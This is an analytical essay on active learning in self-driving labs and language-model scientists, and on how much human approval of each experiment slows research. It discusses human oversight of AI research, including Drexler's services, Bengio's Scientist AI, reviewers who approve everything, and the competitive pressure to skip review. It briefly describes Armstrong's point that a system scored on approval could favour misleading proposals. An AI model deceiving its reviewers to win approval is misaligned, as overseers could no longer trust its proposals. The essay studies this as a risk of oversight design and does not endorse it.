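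Suppose a gene could belong to any of four reactions, all equally likely, and later tests cost £10 on average. Test A costs £10 and splits the hypotheses two against two. Either result leaves two, so J is 1 and the expected total is £20. Test B costs £8 but separates one hypothesis from the other three. It has a 75% chance of leaving three hypotheses, for which J is 2, so its expected total is £8 + 0.75 × £10 × 2, or £23. The program would choose A, although B is cheaper. If B cost £4, its total would be £19 and the program would choose B.

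In the original experiments, this strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest test and a hundredth as much as choosing at random (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004, *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*). It also matched the best human scientists who tried the task. Most of the hundredfold saving probably came from avoiding expensive chemicals. If the two figures refer to the same accuracy, always choosing the cheapest test, regardless of how informative it was, already cut costs about 33-fold, and choosing informative tests as well cut them by another factor of three.

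The machine designed its experiments and interpreted the results without human help, but people still moved the trays of yeast in and out of the incubators. Ross King, who led the project, said in a press release that the robot worked "under our supervision" on relatively simple problems (Innovations Report, *World's first "robot scientist" proves a major success in the lab*, 2004). The robot rediscovered gene functions that biologists already knew.

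In 2005, King and colleagues published plans for a more capable successor, Adam. It would have a freezer, incubators and robot arms, so that it could start more than 1,000 experiments a day and run unattended for days. They also expanded the model of yeast to 1,166 genes, because a machine that lacks existing biological knowledge is unlikely to find anything new. *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that Adam generated and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes, and that the researchers confirmed its conclusions by hand. According to Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*, Adam made 12 discoveries, which King called modest but real.

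Adam could therefore take a wider range of actions than the first machine. The researchers wanted those actions partly to get better data, since about 25% of the first machine's judgments of whether yeast had grown were wrong, mostly because of contamination. The added actions helped Adam learn, but they did so by making the laboratory work cleaner and faster. Adam's aim was still to work out what yeast genes do.

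### How Bayesian optimisation picks an experiment

The Robot Scientist chose between a limited number of explanations. Most later systems instead search for the best recipe, such as the one for the strongest alloy or the highest reaction yield, usually by Bayesian optimisation. This method follows the active learning loop, with a model that gives a predicted result for every untested recipe and the uncertainty of each prediction. A common model, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so its predictions are most certain near recipes already tested.

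A popular acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting anything worse as zero. For a model whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, it is

EI(x) = (μ − y*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − y*)/σ.

Here μ is the predicted result for recipe x, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction and y* is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that the recipe beats y*, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

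Suppose the strongest alloy so far withstands 500 megapascals, a unit of pressure, and the model makes these predictions:

| Alloy | Predicted strength (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Chance of beating 500 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, similar to the current best | 505 | 5 | 84% | 5.4 |
| B, unfamiliar | 490 | 40 | 40% | 11.5 |
| C, unfamiliar and less promising | 440 | 40 | 7% | 1.2 |

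The program tests B, even though the model predicts that B will be weaker than the current best, because B could turn out to be much stronger. If B reaches only 480, the model lowers its predictions for similar alloys and their uncertainty. It might then predict 482 for one of them, with an uncertainty of 10. That alloy's expected improvement would be only about 0.1, so the program would test A next.

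This looks like curiosity followed by caution, but the program repeats the same calculation each time. It also considers only the next experiment.

### Gains in self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory combines such a program with robots that carry out the experiments. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much the choosing saves, separately from the speed of the robots. Their main measure is the acceleration factor,

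AF = n_ref/n_AL,

where n_AL is the number of experiments the program needs to reach a given result and n_ref is the number that a reference method needs.

Acceleration factors in the 42 reviewed studies ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. A laboratory that picks recipes at random needs about 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one in the top 1%. An acceleration factor of 6 would reduce that to about 12, saving nearly two months if each experiment takes a day.

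There are reasons to be cautious about the larger factors. The hundredfold gain came from a simulation fitted to earlier experiments on thin metal films. Of the 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, only seven came from new physical experiments run for the comparison. Some studies compared the program with random choice, others with an evenly spaced grid or another algorithm. The reviewers found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only about 40% measured the benefit, so laboratories with disappointing results may be missing.

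A program that chooses experiments can greatly reduce the number needed but improve the result only slightly. One laboratory used such a program to search for the toughest design of a 3D-printed structure, and it needed 18 times fewer experiments than testing a grid of 600 designs. After equal numbers of experiments, though, the program's best design was at most about 1.2 times as tough as the grid's.

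One study compared Bayesian optimisation with 50 chemists, a harder test than comparing it with random choice. Each chemist could run up to 100 simulated experiments, based on real measurements, to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists, who started with knowledge the program lacked, had 15% higher yields over the first five experiments. But the program made better use of the results and was ahead on average by the fifteenth experiment. Within 50 experiments, it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

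Gwern predicts that the advantage of choosing data will grow with harder tasks and larger datasets. Adesiji and colleagues found that acceleration tended to increase with the number of ingredients or settings to adjust, as he would expect. But the program's lead in quality over random choice peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per setting, or 40 to 80 experiments with four settings, and then shrank. Random choice slowly catches up as it covers more of the possibilities, so a laboratory that can test nearly everything gains little by choosing the order.

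Active learning works better in laboratories than it did for image classifiers because laboratories come much closer to the conditions the theorems assume. A machine can usually make the exact sample it selects and measure it fairly reliably before choosing the next one. It also has to find only one good recipe, whereas a classifier has to label every kind of photograph correctly.

### Running calculations without asking anyone

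In some of the most automated systems for choosing experiments, the experiments are computer calculations. Scientists who simulate materials need to know the forces between atoms. They can calculate these forces with density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics, but each calculation is slow. So they train a neural network or similar model on a limited number of calculations and use it to predict the rest.

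*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies of how to choose these calculations. In one common method, researchers train three to eight models on the same problem and let the simulation run. When the models' predictions for an arrangement of atoms differ too much, the software pauses the simulation, runs the slow calculation for that arrangement, retrains the models and continues. One set of models learned to describe liquid water, several kinds of ice and the surface between water and air from only 814 calculations.

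Choosing calculations this way often cuts the number needed about tenfold when the model is for a single material. Chepkasov and colleagues add that the uncertainty estimates are often least reliable where they matter most, and that the field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-designed random sample. In medical scans, comparing active learning with such a sample removed much of its apparent advantage.

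Large pretrained models of atomic forces now exist too, trained on fixed datasets of tens of millions of atomic arrangements. Researchers increasingly use active learning to choose the extra data that a pretrained model needs for a particular job, such as simulating a damaged crystal.

Software that runs its own calculations is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, since it executes what it selects. Letting it do so is very useful, because nobody wants to be interrupted thousands of times to give approval. But its only action is to produce a set of numbers, and a tenfold saving has given no one a reason to let it do anything else.

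### Twenty years with goals set by people

Machines in physical laboratories that once only moved liquids can now make a powder, heat it, measure it and try again, and mobile robots carry samples between instruments that used to be separate. The way these laboratories choose experiments has changed less. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Science*, find that even the most integrated ones work towards objectives that people specify, within a fixed set of adjustable settings. The most integrated include A-Lab, which makes new inorganic materials, and RoboChem, which improves chemical reactions. When an experiment fails, such a laboratory changes the settings rather than checking whether its theory is wrong.

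A defender of Gwern could reply that wider choices would always have helped, but engineers didn't know how to build a machine that could make those choices. Zhuang and colleagues similarly argue that better learning calls for more agency. They say that long investigations stall unless a system can decide what to measure and revise its hypotheses as well as choose the next recipe, and that to do this it needs to read the instruments and act through them.

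This is plausible, and it means the history of Bayesian optimisation can't refute the claim that agency would improve learning. But it does count against the idea that developers reach agency by extending a system that chooses data. A system that ranks alloys by expected improvement can't generate the hypothesis that the furnace is faulty, however many alloys it ranks, so developers have to add that ability separately.

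### Two language-model scientists

Language models supplied the missing ability. According to *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), their skill with language, reasoning and software tools led to the shift from specialised predictors to systems that form hypotheses and plan experiments. Two such systems from 2025 have laboratory results. Robin, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The Virtual Lab, from researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, designed nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, against newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

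| | Robin | Virtual Lab |
|---|---|---|
| What people decided | Which disease to study | Which problem to solve and what each round of discussion should cover |
| What the language models decided | Which biological process to target, which drugs to test, what to test next and what the results meant | Which existing nanobodies to modify, which software to use and which mutations to propose |
| Who ran the laboratory work | People | People |
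| What they found | Ripasudil, an eye drug already in use for glaucoma, helped retinal cells in a dish to clear away debris | Of 92 designs, two bound better to a recent variant and still bound to the original virus |

Robin went further as an experimenter than the Virtual Lab because it used its results to choose what to do next. After one drug worked in the first round, Robin proposed measuring which genes the drug affected, analysed the data and suggested more drugs, including ripasudil. The Virtual Lab produced its designs before the laboratory tested them. Neither finding is a treatment yet. A drug that works on cells in a dish may not work in a patient's eye, and a nanobody that binds to a virus may not stop an infection.

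People carried out the experiments, as Zhuang and colleagues note, so Wei and colleagues are too generous in placing both systems at the level of "full agentic discovery", which they define as carrying out the whole cycle of research independently. By Karnofsky's definition, Robin was arguably a tool. It recommended what data to collect and why, and people decided whether to collect them, which is almost exactly the arrangement he proposed in 2012.

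So the machines with the narrowest choices run their own experiments, while Robin, which had some of the widest, relied on people to run them. How well a system chooses experiments and whether it carries them out are separate design decisions. Anyone who can connect Bayesian optimisation to a robot can also connect a language model to one. Some laboratories have done so, but they could have benefited from the model's ideas without it.

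### Do language models choose better experiments?

Direct comparisons of language models with Bayesian optimisation have given mixed results. In 2025, MacKnight and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested both on six collections of chemical reactions whose results were already known. The best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five collections with a single goal, especially where good conditions were rare. Bayesian optimisation did better on the sixth, which required a trade-off between goals.

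Gupta, Hartford and Liu reached nearly the opposite conclusion that year, using problems about the effects of genes and the properties of molecules. Standard statistical methods consistently beat the language models. When the researchers shuffled the experimental results so that the feedback was false, the models did no worse. The models had apparently been choosing experiments based on their training data and made little use of the results.

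Both results make sense if a language model resembles the 50 chemists, who led at first because of what they already knew. Background knowledge matters most when good recipes are rare and the budget is small. It can also inflate a model's score on a test built from published reactions, because the model may have seen similar results in its training text. But a system that ignores the results of its experiments isn't doing active learning, even if its first guesses are good.

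Laboratories can combine the two. CRESt, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2025, uses language models to draw on scientific papers and earlier results and narrow the possible recipes to a promising set. Bayesian optimisation then uses a decades-old formula to choose which of those to test. Over three months, CRESt's robots tested more than 900 compositions and found a fuel-cell catalyst, made from eight elements, that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

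Newer language models seem to handle evidence better. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes SciResearch-Eval, a test from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which a model has to work out how an unknown material conducts and stores heat. The model receives the data from one heating experiment and can design four more. It also gets a simulator that may leave out relevant physics, and it isn't told when this happens. When the simulator was incomplete, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 still gave reliable answers at their default settings, while older models did not. The two newer models succeeded by checking where the simulator was accurate and adjusting their estimates accordingly.

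Ordinary Bayesian optimisation doesn't do this, because it assumes that the kind of model it has been given is correct. A search for a single cut-off can miss a second region of failure for the same reason. The test took place on a computer and was very short, with only four experiments. Even so, it gives the best reason yet to think that general intelligence improves the choice of experiments. Gwern's claim is different: that choosing experiments improves intelligence.

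### AI systems that do AI research

Research on AI gives language models more freedom than a chemistry laboratory does, because they can run most experiments by writing code. Clark describes a test called FrontierML, in which a model gets up to $200 to spend on data and computing power and has to train another model for a task such as generating screenshots. With $10 per task, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the average score across 21 tasks by 45.4 points, and with $200 by 58.8 points. A human researcher raised it by 56 points with $10 and 66.1 points with $200. More money let the models learn more by experiment, as Gwern would predict. But the models were already capable agents when the test began, and they still made poorer use of the money than the human did.

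Companies now use such agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents affect its own research. It estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

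The agents did best at jobs that involve little choice of experiment. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed.

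Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found similar weaknesses when it gave models its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models averaged 65% of the marks set for work that met the group's usual standards. In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer ones, and none met its standard for employees on any task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

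In AI research, then, the agents came first, and they do not yet have good experimental judgement. OpenAI built general coding agents, used them for research because they could save people time, and then found out how well they chose experiments. This reverses the order in Gwern's argument, in which a system becomes an agent by getting better at choosing experiments.

### Where the agency came from

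The systems that gain most from choosing experiments have not become the most like agents, as they should have if experiment choice were the source of agency. Software that chooses which atomic calculations to run avoids about 90% of them in many cases, but it still can only run calculations. Robin made much broader decisions, but nobody has measured whether it needs fewer experiments than a simpler method would. Its breadth came from language models that companies had trained on general text and then improved for chatting, coding and reasoning.

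Once a general model exists, though, the value of experiments gives people a reason to connect it to a laboratory. Clark describes Petrichor, a new company that is building a biology laboratory for AI models to use as they now use web search. A model will be able to describe an experiment in plain language and receive the results without a person passing them on. Customers may want this to save time or wages, but a model that can request experiments outside a fixed list can also learn things that the listed ones would not show. Here the learning argument explains why people give an agent an extra power, not how the agent came to exist.

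AI research could still strengthen the argument, because what the agents learn can be used to build their successors. Unlike a drug discovered by Robin, a better training method can make the next model more intelligent. A company that didn't let its models choose experiments might then fall behind in intelligence as well as speed, as Gwern predicted. In one of the first signs of this, OpenAI's researchers recently said that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key ideas for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, and one of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

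## How much is lost when people approve each choice?

The loss depends mainly on how long each experiment takes and how often the system has to stop for approval. Gwern's argument holds only if the loss is large. A tool can propose an experiment, as Robin did, and learn from the result once people have run it. If waiting for those people hardly slows the tool down, its owner gets most of the benefit of active learning without building an agent.

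### Amdahl's law

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern bases his case for a large loss on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one of its steps gets faster. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Even if the step takes no time at all, the process can't become more than 1/(1 − p) times as fast, so removing a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 11%. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the program itself becomes, the firm can at most double its speed while the overseer stays.

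Suppose that someone spends an hour reviewing each experiment before it starts. If the experiment takes 24 hours, as when a laboratory grows yeast, each cycle takes 25 hours, which is about 4% longer. If the experiment is a software simulation that takes one minute, each cycle takes 61 minutes, which is 61 times as long. Review also takes up a larger share of each cycle as machines get faster. If better robots cut the 24-hour experiment to one hour, review would take up half of the cycle.

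Approvals also have to wait for reviewers' working hours. If a result arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and the reviewer returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, the machine stands idle for 63 hours before the review begins. A laboratory can avoid some of this delay by approving the next experiments while the current ones are running, but then the latest results can't influence the choice.

People can also approve many experiments at once. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a project in which a team tested 30 catalysts in parallel in two hours. Reviewing each catalyst for an hour would add 30 hours, but reviewing the whole set in an hour would add only one. Time spent with people isn't always lost, either. *The convergent laboratory* attributes the project's success less to automation alone than to building human expertise into the learning loop.

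### Three rounds instead of ten

Approving experiments in batches loses something, because no choice within a batch can depend on the results of the others. For many problems the loss is small. In the search for a machine part's cut-off temperature, binary search needed ten tests, which had to be run one at a time, to narrow the gap to about 1/1,000 of the range. An engineer who can run nine tests at once can space them evenly to divide the range into ten parts and find the part that contains the cut-off. Two more rounds of nine narrow the gap to 1/1,000.

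| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Random testing would take about 2,000 tests. Adding a second round to a fixed plan saves more than 900 tests, but going from three rounds to ten saves only 17.

If each test takes a day and each approval another day, ten rounds take 20 days and three rounds take six. The supervised engineer with nine machines therefore finishes before an agent that runs one test at a time, which needs ten days. An agent with nine machines would need only three days, so supervision still doubles the time. The engineer keeps control and can still choose tests adaptively, but this requires 17 more tests than running them one at a time, and three days of waiting for approval.

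### Batched bandits

Statisticians have worked out how few rounds are enough for a common kind of problem, the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A doctor has several treatments of unknown quality and has to choose one for each of T patients, giving as few of them as possible a worse treatment than the best. The usual measure of failure is regret:

R = Tμ* − Σ E[μ(πₜ)],

where μ* is the average result of the best treatment, πₜ is the treatment that patient t receives, μ(πₜ) is that treatment's average result, and the sum runs over all the patients. If one treatment cures 60% of patients and the other cures 50%, giving 1,000 patients the worse one costs 100 cures, so the regret is 100.

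In the batched version, the doctor sees results only at the end of each batch. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies this for two treatments. The method gives each treatment to equal numbers of patients within a batch, then tests whether one is clearly better. If so, all later patients receive it. If neither is clearly better before the last batch, the doctor picks the treatment with the higher average so far.

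With M batches of the right sizes, the worst-case regret grows as T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). A doctor who can react to every single result has a worst-case regret that grows as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million patients would give roughly these figures:

| Batches | Growth of worst-case regret | With a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
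| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| One per patient | √T | 1,000 |

The number of batches needed to match the √T rate grows only as log log T. Perchet and colleagues' formula, the base-2 logarithm of the natural logarithm of T, gives 3.8 for a million patients and 4.4 for a billion. A few batches are enough because each is much larger than the one before. With three batches and a million patients, the doctor would look at the results after a few thousand patients and again after roughly 100,000. A large difference between the treatments shows up in the first batch, before many patients have received the worse one. If the difference is too small to show up there, the worse treatment does little harm to each patient who receives it, so the next batch can safely be much larger.

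In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019), Gao, Han and colleagues extended this to any number of treatments and proved that the number of batches must grow at least as fast as log log T. They also found that adjusting batch sizes as results arrive is hardly better than fixing them beforehand, so a laboratory could schedule its review meetings before the first experiment. In their simulations with three treatments and 50,000 trials, four batches performed almost as well as a standard method with no limit on batches.

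However, a doctor with batches needs more of them to match the fully adaptive doctor on problems easier than the worst case. When one treatment is much better, a doctor who reacts to every result drops the worse one after a few patients, while a doctor with batches has to finish the first batch. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method whose regret is at most about T^(1/B) times the best achievable, where T is the number of patients and B is the number of batches. With a million patients, that factor is 100 for three batches, 10 for six and 2.7 for fourteen. Once B reaches a constant multiple of log T, extra batches can reduce regret by no more than a constant factor. Fourteen reviews are more work than four, but far less than a million.

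Sometimes an agent would have to work in batches too. Perchet and colleagues considered a study that checked patients for sexually transmitted infections six months after treatment. With their batch sizes, such a study would take a year and a half. UCB2, an older adaptive method, could use as many as 56 batches and take 28 years. UCB2 generally had lower regret in their simulations, though in one set a method with five batches did better than UCB2 with roughly 50. Removing the human reviewer from this study would save almost no time, because the delay comes from waiting six months to check each batch of patients.

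Batching is easy in bandit problems because the list of options is fixed, but it works badly when each answer determines the next question. Suppose a system follows a trail of documents, each of which points to one of ten others. Reading three documents one after another takes three requests. Fetching everything it might need for those three steps in a single round means requesting 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 documents. Web research and debugging are often like this, and requiring a person to approve every step harms learning most in such tasks.

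### Drexler's services

The best-known proposal for keeping people in control of fast research is Comprehensive AI Services, from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Instead of one general agent, people would have a large collection of AI systems that each perform particular tasks, including developing new systems. Some of these systems could be agents, but they would be products of the research and would not drive it.

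Drexler separates three things that people can do in research. Participation means acting inside the research loop, guidance means setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring means watching for problems so that someone can intervene. He argues that only participation has to slow the research down. People could leave the testing of new algorithms to machines while still deciding what the research is for and stopping it if something looks wrong.

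This is a good answer to Amdahl's law, but a service that runs thousands of experiments without asking is no longer a tool. It is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, however narrow its task. Drexler would keep it safe by separating basic research on algorithms from applications that affect the world directly. That works only if the separation holds and the people who monitor the research understand a problem in time to stop it. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital as a warning, arguing that no profitable firm of its kind can keep many people in the loop, which makes it hard for anyone to find a fault before the losses mount.

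Drexler expects people to keep the larger decisions even under competition. He accepts that machines will handle missile guidance and financial trading, where hesitating means losing. But long-term plans allow time for thought, and a system that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. In a laboratory, software might choose the next sample while people choose which disease to study. Drexler points out that laws and institutions already require human oversight of biomedical experiments on living subjects. He suggests using AI to describe the likely human consequences of each research plan, so reviewers can focus on the plans that need their attention.

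### Byrnes's oracle and Bengio's experiment generator

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle, a system that only answers questions. It would learn by predicting data and have no concept of itself as something that acts in the world. To look for a cancer cure, people would ask it for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. The oracle might describe a scientist combining two therapies, and people would then try the combination themselves.

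Byrnes took Gwern's essay to be mostly about self-improvement, so he had the oracle suggest changes to its own design, which people would then make. He thought this would be "kinda slower, but probably good enough", partly because people could eventually ask the oracle how to build a safe agent. Whether it is good enough depends on what people have to approve. If each new version takes three months to train and a week to review, the review adds about 8% to the time. If the improvement comes from thousands of tests that take a few minutes each, people can't approve them one by one without losing most of the speed.

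Bengio and colleagues describe in more detail how their Scientist AI would choose experiments. The system keeps many competing theories, each with a probability, and proposes experiments with a high expected information gain. People then perform or simulate the experiments and add the results to its data. Because nobody could list every possible experiment, Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to generate them:

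1. The generator proposes a candidate experiment.
2. The Scientist AI picks a relevant theory, with more probable theories coming up more often.
3. It imagines a result that the experiment might give if that theory were true.
4. From many such cases, another network learns to estimate how much information an experiment would provide.
5. The generator learns to propose experiments with high estimates more often.

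This training uses imagined results, so it can run at full speed without waiting for anyone's approval. The generator can also draw a varied batch of good experiments instead of a single best one. Before people see a proposed experiment, the Scientist AI would estimate its risk of harm and reject it if the risk were too high.

Bengio and colleagues say that this removes the need for reinforcement learning agents in scientific discovery. The batch results make that believable for experiments that take days. But Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much slower the arrangement would be when experiments take seconds, as they do in much of AI research.

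### What people approve in today's laboratories

Recent descriptions of self-driving laboratories disagree about how much people decide. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a person still judges whether the proposed experiments are feasible, useful and informative. King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that selects, runs and analyses experiments autonomously within a set domain. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) counts Adam and A-Lab among a few platforms that do all this with minimal human intervention. The interventions it studies are repairs, in which an operator remotely steers a robot arm to pick up a dropped vial or replace a missing holder while the software continues to choose the experiments.

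In a November 2026 campaign, described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent access to an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. The agent's task was to find which of 28 small wells contained the most of a certain dye. The researcher approved the objective, the method, the number of measurements and the permitted wells once, at the start. The agent could then choose and submit measurements without asking again, and the researcher could stop it at any time.

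The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each submission had needed approval, someone would have had to answer 13 requests, or the instrument would have been idle.

The researcher overrode the agent's most important choice, which was which wells to skip. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The agent still decided the order and which wells to repeat. Liu and colleagues later replayed the stored results to test how much the lost choice mattered. The agent reached the best well at about its seventh measurement, while a random order took 14.5 on average. The override therefore led to about 20 more measurements than were needed to find the best well, but it also gave the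 researchers a complete set of data.

A single campaign can't establish how often people overrule such systems. Many laboratories would have to count the proposals their staff accept, change and reject. But this one does suggest a form of control that takes less work than approving each choice. The researcher approved limits, and software enforced them, refusing 12 of the agent's requests in the first 52 minutes. The campaign also shows how a limit can change without going through the approval process. The system had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign's records.

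### Reviewers who approve everything

Supervision is worth its delay only if reviewers catch mistakes. Gwern argues that they gradually stop catching them, because people check a system less as they come to trust it, and lose the skill to check it. His example is "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

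In chess, though, a mistake can at most lose the game. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 experiments, of which 20 are bad. A reviewer catches half of the bad ones, or 10, but also blocks 5% of the good ones, or 49. If a bad experiment only wastes a day, the reviewer does more harm than good. If it destroys equipment worth 100 experiments, catching 10 saves the equivalent of 1,000 experiments. King warns that AI scientists could automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, and even a mediocre reviewer can be worth keeping for such actions.

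Armstrong pointed out that approval can also favour misleading proposals. Suppose an honest proposal is worth 10 units and has a 50% chance of approval, while a more appealing one is worth 6 and is certain to be approved. A system that maximises the expected result chooses the second, since 6 is more than 5. Drexler would score each proposal by its value if accepted, so that the system compares 10 with 6 and gains nothing from persuasion. He admits that competition may work against this, because worse advice often sells better.

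### Would a general learner replace the services?

Byrnes doubted one part of Drexler's plan. He expected that, with the right neural network design, a system that learned from the internet by prediction would leave "little narrow AI services in the dust". In an online discussion of Drexler's report, one reader answered a similar worry by arguing that a general learning method needn't have goals of its own, so developers could put it inside each service without making the service more of an agent. Another reader mostly agreed but predicted that someone would build a general agent anyway, because it would bring economic benefits that the services had not brought.

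Much of what both sides expected has since happened with language models. A single general model now does work that once took many separate programs, and developers have built agents from it. But Drexler's division between participation, guidance and monitoring doesn't require separate programs. A laboratory can give a general model one limited task and review what it produces, as Robin's researchers did.

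### One defector

Even a small loss might matter if rivals refuse to accept it. In the 2016 Hacker News discussion of Gwern's essay, a commenter objected that his argument would apply equally well to giving AI good values or to not building AI at all, because ignoring safety is always cheaper and faster. The commenter said that nobody concludes from this that safe AI is impossible, only that it is hard to achieve in time, and saw no reason to treat tool AI as hopeless.

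Gwern answered that the cases differ. He knew of no repeated demonstrations that giving an AI good values would make it perform systematically worse, and no good theoretical reason to expect it. A safe AI might turn out as capable as an unsafe one, and its owners could then compete. He thought evidence from reinforcement learning, active learning and adaptive trials counted against tools, and that everyone who stuck to them would be at an enormous disadvantage to a single defector, whose rewards would keep growing.

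The commenter then listed other arguments of the same form: a company that gives up 10% of its speed for safety work will lose to one that doesn't; an AI without morals has more options than one with them, and even a tiny advantage compounds; and a few countries will build nuclear weapons and use them to take over the Earth. Each has some merit, the commenter wrote, but "They all require quantification and comparison against countervailing forces", such as laws, the consciences of programmers and the power of allied rivals.

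The commenter was right to ask for numbers, because the disadvantage depends on how much time review adds. Suppose an unsupervised company doubles its capability every year. If review makes each doubling take 4% longer, a supervised company is about five months behind after ten years. If review makes each doubling take twice as long, the supervised company is five years behind and has a thirty-second of its rival's capability. Gwern's "enormous disadvantage" fits the second case much better than the first, and the work on batches suggests that a company with slow experiments can usually stay close to the first case.

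Laws can also remove the advantage of skipping review by making everyone wait. Perchet and colleagues note that the rules for drug approval already require trials to proceed in batches. A drug company that let software run its trials without review would gain little, because it couldn't sell the drug. Such a rule is much harder to enforce on experiments run on a company's own computers, because outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone reviewed them. These are often the shortest experiments, so review slows them the most.
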